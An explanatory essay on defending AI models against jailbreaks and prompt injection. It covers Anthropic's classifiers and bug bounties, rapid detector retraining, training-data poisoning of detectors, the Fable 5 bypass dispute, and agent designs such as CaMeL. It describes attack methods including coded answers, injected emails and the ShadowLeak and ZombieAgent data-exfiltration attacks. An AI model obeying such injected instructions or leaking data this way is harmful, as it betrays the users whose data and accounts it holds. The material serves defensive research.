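About 183 people spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. The participants had a description of the system, and after a first submission they learned which of their answers had passed, more than a real attacker would usually find out.

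However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone. It blocked over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone, but needed 23.7% more computing power. The participants hadn't attacked this version, so the thousands of hours of testing are only indirect evidence about it. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty for the first generation eventually produced one universal jailbreak.

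Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that even a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would reveal a worrying gap. The prototype had such gaps. The most successful participant combined several attacks to get fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer on each of ten steps, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. This argument is reasonable for novices but less reassuring for someone who needs help with only one or two steps.

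### Judging the answer together with the request

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor. They had found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request across harmless-looking text. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Glukhov and colleagues had warned of such coded answers in 2023.

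Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very comforting, because the large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They then paid people to attack both systems and counted the serious vulnerabilities. An attack counted as serious if, on more than five of eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

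These are small numbers. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would turn up in the second test by chance about a quarter of the time.

The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run than the old design, so the researchers split the work into two stages. A classifier that costs less to run reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they only trigger a second check, not a refusal. Testing an early two-stage system with 569,000 queries revealed five serious vulnerabilities. None of these gave an attacker detailed answers to all eight questions, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

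In the final version, the first stage is a cheap probe on the protected model's activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a separate classifier also scores the exchange. The system combines the two scores as

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Here each z is a score before conversion to a probability. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries, testers found one serious vulnerability in this version and no universal jailbreak.

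Together, the three newer systems had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, still less than half the old rate, so luck is less likely to explain the whole improvement. But the researchers changed some of the questions and the payments between tests, and the systems protected different models. Anthropic also designed and tested the protected models and sells them, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

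In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final version flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. Fomin's probe would flag about 68,000 harmless requests in a million. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for its first system, but this exaggerates the improvement, since Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the first system refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The greater gain was in efficiency, as the final version adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

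Nobody has tested Anthropic's classifiers and the four injection detectors in the same way, so it isn't clear how much better Anthropic's design is. The classifiers also have an easier task in some respects. They cover a narrow subject, and a user who wants weapons instructions has to get them into the answer, where the classifiers can read them. An injection may only need the agent to send an email that looks the same as one the user wanted.

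### Looking across requests

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, later reported an automated attack that got past classifiers of this kind but triggered many flags in the process. The institute therefore recommends that defenders also look for suspicious patterns across requests.

A detector that judges one request at a time has the same weakness as an expenses program that checks one claim at a time. The defender can instead count flags for each account. If a detector flags 0.05% of harmless requests, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests a month will get one flag every two months on average. If the flags were independent, the chance of getting ten or more in a month would be less than one in a billion. An attacker who has to try hundreds of variants would quickly get more than ten flags. The institute used accounts exempt from bans, and it expects that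 repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned.

In practice, flags aren't independent. A chemist may ask many similar questions and get flagged for most of them, so someone should look at the requests before closing the account. Attackers can spread their tries over many accounts so that each gets few flags. Counting flags doesn't help when attackers can download the detector, because they can do all their testing in private and send only the input that works.

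## How quickly can a detector be corrected after a new attack, and at what cost?

Even after a developer closes an attacker's account, other people can use the input that finally worked until somebody corrects the detector. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, argued that developers should put more effort into making that correction quickly. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences for language models within hours of their release, and a decade of research on defending against altered images had made little progress. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears, instead of waiting for a defence that nobody can break.

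### Many variants from one example

Training a detector takes many examples, but a defender who has just noticed a new jailbreak may have only one. Peng and colleagues had a language model summarise the strategy behind the observed jailbreak and then write new jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 such attempts for each strategy and called the technique "jailbreak proliferation".

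They tested it on six published jailbreak strategies, such as putting a request into code or leading up to it over several messages. For each strategy they also prepared a variant that the defence would not see in training, such as a different code. They then compared five ways of using the generated examples:

- retraining an existing detector, Meta's Llama Guard 2
- having a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, and blocking whatever matches
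- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts
- showing the detector the five most similar known attacks along with each new prompt
- adding a passage to the user's prompt that is meant to neutralise the attack

Retraining worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks more than 240-fold when they used the same strategy and more than 15-fold when they used the unseen variant. Of every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before, about 4 still succeeded in the first case and 64 in the second. The text patterns cut the success rate more than 15-fold for the same strategy but did much worse on the variants, which is the weakness Brumley and colleagues had found in patterns from captured attacks.

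When the researchers retrained the detector on only the observed jailbreaks, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average. With the full set of generated examples, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, and retraining caused the smallest increase. However, Peng and colleagues took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same public collection of chats. They acknowledge that the detector may partly have adapted to that collection, so it could refuse more of other users' harmless requests than the test showed.

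The unseen variants are also an easier test than a real attacker would be, because the researchers chose them in advance and nobody revised an attack after trying it on the corrected detector. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the correction works may design new strategies to exploit it.

### Noticing the attack

The researchers gave each method its examples, so their results don't show how long a defender would take to find an example. They assume that people or another model, checking more slowly, can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it.

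The time it takes to notice an attack may matter more than the speed of retraining. Suppose people use a new jailbreak ten times a day, the developer notices it after 30 days, and the corrected detector is running one day later. By then the jailbreak has worked about 310 times. Halving the time to notice it would have prevented 150 of those uses, compared with five for halving the time to correct the detector.

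Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company tries to detect attacks on its weapons classifiers. It rechecks conversations afterwards with slower, more accurate classifiers, pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets. Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but fixing a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months.

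Anthropic requires customers who use its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it can watch for attacks and investigate jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledges that this policy has "real costs" for its relationship with customers.

A developer can also look for attacks before anyone uses them. In December 2025 OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas web browser after using an internal automated attacker to find a new class of prompt injections. The same week, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who named "rapid response loops" as part of the company's plan to stay ahead of attackers.

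Even a quick correction comes too late for the first victims, so Peng and colleagues recommend against relying on quick correction alone when a single harmful answer can do great damage. This approach suits harms that take a long time to carry out. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a correction within ten days could cut off the help before the work is finished. But an injection that makes an assistant forward a confidential email does its harm the first time it works.

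### Attacks that change gradually

Some detectors can keep up with new attacks without anyone labelling them. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, sorted by date. They used votes on a website that listed jailbreaks to estimate how common many of them were each day. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

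Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, treating them all as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining this way worked as well as having people label every prompt, because most new jailbreaks resembled ones the detector could already recognise.

The detector's own labels would be wrong for completely new attacks, so Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor. It splits a suspected jailbreak from the harmful question it carries, then tests whether the jailbreak also gets the model to answer other harmful questions. The monitor found some kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed. Its false positive rate was 1%, so they suggest using it to alert human analysts.

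The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. An attacker who knew about the detector would have a reason to avoid anything that resembled last week's jailbreaks.

### Corrections in sixteen hours

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor has rapidly corrected a commercial detector. Sangfor's staff first take about two hours to confirm that the detector is missing a new kind of attack or harmful content and to collect at least 30 examples. Language models then take about eight hours to write and check some 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Retraining takes another six hours. Some rounds need a further stage of training, which brings the total to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work themselves.

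Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor examples. Sangfor counts a threat as dealt with when the detector's F1 score on it reaches 95 out of 100, so some attacks still get through. The reported hours exclude the time before staff learned of the threat, often from a customer.

Correcting a detector can reduce false alarms. Sangfor's original detector caught 97.4% of attacks that used role-play but flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play. After the correction, it caught 97.7% and flagged 1.7%. The harmless training examples probably explain much of the drop in false alarms, since the detector learns from them that role-play alone isn't a sign of an attack.

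However, each correction helped mainly against the threat it targeted. The researchers closely followed six threats, one of which disguised requests in mathematical notation. The detector's F1 score on that threat rose only from 58 to 69 while Sangfor corrected the detector for the other five. The score reached 97 after a correction for the mathematical threat itself.

Sangfor could automate more of this, but Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start to make it harder for attackers to plant bad examples in the training data. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues tampered with 1% of a detector's training data and made it flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of harmful ones. A system such as *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which automatically collects new jailbreaks from the web, needs some protection against such tampering.

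Automatic discovery can also miss a threat. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates itself when it detects inputs that look unusual. In Ming and colleagues' tests, two new categories of misinformation never triggered an update because the requests looked ordinary.

### The bypass of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a disputed jailbreak led a government to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners.

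Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or a second model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost access at about 10 p.m. that day.

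Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

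Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gives no figure for the increase.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the "safety margin".

Lowering a classifier's threshold can help it catch a new attack. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and every dangerous request scores at least 0.8. A threshold just below 0.8 would catch them all until an attacker found wording that lowered a request's score by 0.2. If the developer then lowers the threshold to 0.5, the classifier blocks these disguised requests, which still score at least 0.6. But it now also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

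The same disguise would get a harmless request through if it lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.45. Anthropic would call this a minor jailbreak, because it unlocks only a request inside the margin. A more serious jailbreak unlocks a particular harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic says every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June was minor.

The margin in this example protects against any disguise that lowers the score by less than 0.3. Nobody knows in advance how far the best disguise can lower a real classifier's score, so a wider margin makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

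### Was it ordinary bug-fixing?

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes.

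Moussouris considers this normal defensive work. She argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model worse at helping defenders. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with other models they use.

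Anthropic agrees with much of this. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. It describes the work as routine and defensive, but trained a classifier to block it.

Moussouris was wrong if she meant that nobody could block the technique, since the new classifier usually does. But she was right that blocking it has a drawback. A test of a security fix often has to trigger the original flaw, so a defender and an attacker can ask for the same script. If their requests are identical, a classifier can't block one without blocking the other, just as it can't tell whether a customer or a thief is asking to redirect a parcel.

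The case for blocking the technique would be stronger than the flaws in the report make it if asking for repairs could also get Fable 5 to reveal flaws that no other public model can find, because attackers would then gain something new. Anthropic says it wants to block that ability, but that the technique didn't expose it. By Anthropic's account, then, the correction did little to hold back attackers and made the model less useful to programmers, though it may have helped to end the export controls.

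Outsiders can't easily check that account, because most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product available again, and from an expert Anthropic chose to consult. Anthropic reports that US government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informative, to CJS-4, for a critical one. CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four criteria:

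- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique

Assessors add up the four scores to find an initial level. They can raise it, for example if there is no quick way to block the jailbreak, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

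Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find that flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same answer would add nothing and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

If weaker models can do everything in the Amazon report, that bypass would also start at CJS-0. Scoring it this way seems reasonable for deciding whether to withdraw one model while its competitors stay available. But because the scale measures only what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, a jailbreak's score can fall as public models improve, even though its output does as much damage as before. Anthropic also has an interest in where the levels fall, so an independent body would be better placed to set them.

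### Loosening the biology classifier

Corrections can also loosen a detector that blocks too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It knew the block would keep many students, patients and doctors from asking ordinary questions, but the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

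In August 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

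This correction is better than moving a threshold, which would have let through dangerous requests along with harmless ones, because the new rules gave the classifier more information about how the two differ. But Anthropic says only that the new version still "generally" triggers on dangerous content. Without detection rates from before and after, nobody outside the company can tell how much protection the change removed, if any.

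### How this differs from a software patch

After Lowe's repair, Ivan gains nothing from trying to impersonate Alice, no matter how often he tries. But if a classifier blocks a technique in 99% of cases, an attacker might need about 69 independent attempts for an even chance of success, or might find one wording that works every time. Anthropic hasn't published how many cases it tested or how much they varied, so it is hard to know which is closer to the truth.

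The figure also covers only the reported technique, and even the best method Peng and colleagues tested worked much less well on unseen variants. Incomplete software patches also miss variants, but developers can often find the root cause and write another patch. Someone correcting a classifier can usually only add more examples.

Many of these corrections harm honest users. The new Fable 5 classifier sends some programmers to a weaker model because their requests resemble an attack, and the insurer flagged an honest claim when it lowered its threshold. A parameterised query avoids this problem because it accepts the apostrophe in a name like O'Brien.

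Retraining can also weaken protection against older attacks. Sangfor guards against this by keeping training data from every earlier round and testing the new detector on each earlier threat. It still allows the F1 score on an old threat to fall by up to five points in a round. Vercel's tests for its React2Shell filter were stricter, because a new version either passed or failed each one.

When a developer runs a detector on its own servers, a correction can protect all its users at once, whereas a software patch such as Log4j's can take years to reach every copy of a program. Detectors for models that people download don't have this advantage, because users can keep the old detector or remove it.

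## Can rules around the model make an undetected attack harmless?

Correcting a detector helps only after somebody has noticed the attack, but a defender can also limit the damage from attacks that nobody notices. A shop that lets a clerk issue refunds expects some customers to lie, so its software caps what one customer can get, whether or not the clerk believes the story. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends limiting AI agents in the same way. It explains that the most effective injections now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people. One from 2025 looked like a routine email about a staff restructuring and worked half the time in testing. Filters usually miss such messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

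### The confused deputy

Prompt injection can turn an assistant into a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges on an attacker's behalf. Suppose an assistant can read its owner's mailbox and send email from it. A stranger can't do either, but can email the owner. If that email gets the assistant to forward a contract, the stranger has in effect used the owner's access.

David C doubts that developers can cure language models of this confusion, so he recommends using ordinary software to restrict what the model can do. He says developers should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can use. He also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the stranger could do, so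 it couldn't search the mailbox or forward a contract.

Applying this rule doesn't require judging whether the email is malicious. But the owner may want the assistant to act on the email, for example by forwarding an attached invoice. If a single model does all the work, the rule forbids this too.

### An invoice in a stranger's email

One way around the problem is to divide the work between two models, so that only one of them loses its privileges. Willison proposed this "dual LLM" design in 2023. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich extended it in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025) explains the system in detail in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

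Suppose Maria gets an email from a plumber she has never dealt with. She asks her assistant to forward the invoice in it to Tom in accounts, and she types Tom's address. Hidden text in the email tells the assistant to send her contracts to someone else. CaMeL would handle her request like this:

1. A planning model sees Maria's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the invoice and sends it to Tom.
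2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step. It fetches the email and labels it as text from an outsider.
3. A reading model without any tools picks out the invoice. The interpreter gives the invoice the same label, because it came from the email. The planning model never sees it.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks a policy. Here the policy allows an email to go out if the recipient is trusted. Tom's address came from Maria, so the interpreter sends the invoice.

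The hidden text reaches only the reading model. Even if it fools that model completely, no step in the program acts on the contracts, so they stay where they are. As with a parameterised query, the structure of the command is fixed before the untrusted text arrives.

The labels matter when a value from the email decides where something is sent. Suppose Maria had asked the assistant to send the invoice to the accountant named in the email. The attacker still couldn't add a step, but could now choose the recipient. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design had this weakness. In CaMeL, the address carries the email's label, so the interpreter stops and can ask Maria to approve it. A label can also record who may read a piece of data, which lets a policy prevent a private file from being sent to anyone else.

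### Six designs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system around it must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
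|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pick an action from the list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change what the actions contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
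| Dual LLM | A planning model passes on values that a reading model extracted, without seeing them | Choose those values, unless something else checks them |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence earlier steps, such as which database query runs |

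Map-reduce would suit the recruiter in David C's example, whose model screens CVs. If a separate model reads each CV, an applicant who hides an instruction in theirs might improve their own rating but couldn't change anyone else's.

All six designs make the assistant less versatile. A shop's chatbot built as an action selector can send customers a link to their last order, but it can't answer questions about what is on the order page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss because they think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

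### What an attacker can still change

CaMeL restricts the assistant's actions but can't ensure that the data is true. The plumber's invoice might be a fake bill with a fraudster's bank details, and Tom might pay it. If Maria asks for a summary of the email, the reading model may return a false total or a sentence the attacker dictated, and the assistant will show it to her.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) describe a related design in *CapLite*. Their system decides which changes the agent will make, such as sending a message or a payment, before it reads any outside text. That text then can't add a change, or make one use a recipient, amount or file that the user didn't specify or confirm. It can still affect dates, the body of a message and the final answer to the user. Their benchmark includes one attack that only tries to get a sentence into that answer, but they left it out of their success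 rates because CapLite doesn't defend against it.

An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click on things. The planning model can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with many branches, such as closing a cookie banner if one appears. An advertisement disguised as a cookie banner can then lead the agent to an attacker's site, even though every click follows the plan. Policies help little here because the same click might close a banner or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

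Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and they can get them wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among CaMeL's limitations, along with the risk that people who have to approve too many actions will start approving everything. Willison shares the worry about approvals, and notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was jet-lagged.

Having a model write the policy saves the user this work but can make the policy both too loose and too strict. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a system that works this way, on 15 openly available models, most of them small. Attacks got past the policies on 14 of the 15. The agents also completed fewer of the harmless tasks, down from 59.4% to 43.8%.

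### Security and tasks completed

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks on which Nasr and colleagues broke four detectors. Other researchers have since confirmed that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in this benchmark, but agents using it often failed to do the user's work. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system that the paper introduces. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same result for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model.

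Xu and colleagues found 20 successful attacks in 13,935 attempts against CaMeL, 17 of them on one small model. Their agents completed 24.9% of harmless tasks with CaMeL and 59.4% without it. Much of the loss came from planning models that couldn't write a working program, which happened in 68% of attempts on one model. Repeated repairs also raised CaMeL's token use to about 94,000 per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. The increase was smaller with GPT-4o, a stronger model, for which *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a little under three times the usual number of tokens on the median task.

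CaMeL lowers the task success rate less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks that several agents complete together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests ran CaMeL without any policies, however, and policies can also reduce the number of tasks completed. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

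Better models also make the security benefit harder to measure. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried 949 fixed attacks on GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, none succeeded, so the test couldn't show any improvement from CaMeL. They warn that an attacker who adapts might still get through. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an attacking program that revised its injections after seeing which ones worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

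Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. On an unprotected agent running GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user had specified everything, and 87.5% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text. One such request asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. A planner that sees only this request can't tell which actions the user wants. Some other systems that restrict actions held the attack's success rate to 11% or less even on requests like this, often by letting the agent only read, which also kept it from completing the to-do list.

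CapLite shows that this kind of protection doesn't have to use more computing. None of the same 13,935 attack attempts succeeded against it, and it used about 17,000 tokens per task, fewer than the unprotected agent. But it completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks, barely more than CaMeL on the same models. Its plans can't repeat a step for every item in a list or choose a step based on what the agent finds. It also stops to ask when the user describes a recipient without naming them, and each question counted as a failure in the tests because nobody was there to answer.

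Copying only part of CaMeL may not help at all. *INFUSE* (2026) added a gate to an agent's shell commands, which control its computer directly. The gate's policy came only from the user's request, as CaMeL's plan does, but *INFUSE* didn't rebuild the rest of CaMeL. Attacks succeeded about as often as before. The paper limits this result to its own adaptation.

### Where the tracking stops

CaMeL's labels protect data only if the interpreter applies them everywhere, and Garby and colleagues found a case where it doesn't. In a simplified version, a program sets a variable, "rich," to yes, then changes it to no if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change happens. When the balance is high, the variable stays at yes without a label, so the program can send a message that reveals the balance is high.

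The attacker doesn't write the program, so they can't simply plant this mistake through an email. But a planning model could make it by accident, and CaMeL has no proof that rules out such leaks. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that its labels follow data through every program, except where a developer explicitly writes an exception. An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL run without its policies, and 2 of 1,296 attacks against the agent succeeded.

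Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to go to a colleague named Julie. An injection in the database couldn't change what the first two agents did. But the coordinator's request to the messaging agent included the summary, which contained the injected text. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to Julie.

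Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, if any agent in such a group reads untrusted data, some user request will let that data change the group's plan. Their repair splits each request into an instruction and a set of labelled values. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction, and the receiving agent's planner has no access to the values. On their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with the repair. Like Lowe's repair, theirs stops a message from one conversation being mistaken for something else in another.

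### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

An attacker who wants to steal data needs a way to get it out, and a web address can provide one. When a program opens a link or loads an image, it sends the full address to the site's server, so the site's owner can read any private data the address contains. A developer can try to block this route without recognising the injection that uses it, and OpenAI has tried this more than once in ChatGPT.

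In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware reported an attack they called ShadowLeak. According to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature leak data from a user's Gmail account without the user clicking anything. The researchers expected the technique to work with other connected services, such as Google Drive and Dropbox, according to The Record. OpenAI patched the flaw in early August.

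Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the next attack. By then OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses and let it open links only as it received them, so an injection could no longer make it add private data to an address. But an attacker could supply a set of finished links, and ChatGPT's choice of which ones to open could reveal the data. Radware reported this on 26 September, less than two months after the ShadowLeak patch, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

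The rule against altering links therefore blocked one method of attack without fixing the root cause. ChatGPT could still read private data, follow a stranger's instructions and contact a server the stranger had chosen. Vanhoef and Piessens had got around the first Wi-Fi repair in a similar way, by triggering the same flaw through a sequence of events that the repair's designers had overlooked.

Another of OpenAI's rules had the same kind of gap. ChatGPT can store notes about a user for later conversations, and an attacker could use this memory to make an injection permanent. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still use memory first and the connected service second, and instructions in a file that the user shared could change the memory. Radware showed that an attack could then keep leaking data in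 later chats.

### Checking where a link came from

Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI's next rule let ChatGPT open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had provided it directly. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* explained how such an index works. A separate program records addresses on the public web without access to anyone's chats or accounts. An agent can automatically open an address that exactly matches one in the index. Otherwise, it has to try another site or show the user a warning.

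OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it inadequate because many reputable sites can redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people might learn to ignore them.

The index covers more of the class than the earlier rule did because it blocks an unlisted address whether the agent composed it or the attacker supplied it. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. But the agent's choice among public addresses could in principle still reveal something to the people who run those sites, so the ZombieAgent route may still be open. OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. The linked page may still contain false information or another injection.

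By March 2026 OpenAI was using the check, which it calls Safe Url, in ChatGPT, in its Atlas browser and for searches in Deep Research. Small apps that people build in ChatGPT run in a sandbox (an isolated environment), where any unexpected communication requires the user's consent.

CapLite's stricter rule would have stopped both of Radware's attacks. It treats a web address like the recipient of a message and lets the agent open only addresses the user gave it. Xu and colleagues tested this with injections that told agents to open an attacker's link. These worked in 85 of 168 attempts on unprotected agents and never with CapLite or CaMeL. But under CapLite's rule, an agent can't follow a link it finds on a page, which makes the rule impractical for a research assistant.

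Coding agents are even harder to restrict with a list of allowed actions, because their work can require almost any command. In August 2026 Willison described a case in which a safety classifier let an agent start a malicious program and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop the program. He endorsed the advice to run such agents in a sandbox with limited network access and no passwords or keys inside. An attacker who takes over the agent can still damage the files in the sandbox, but can't steal passwords or keys from it.
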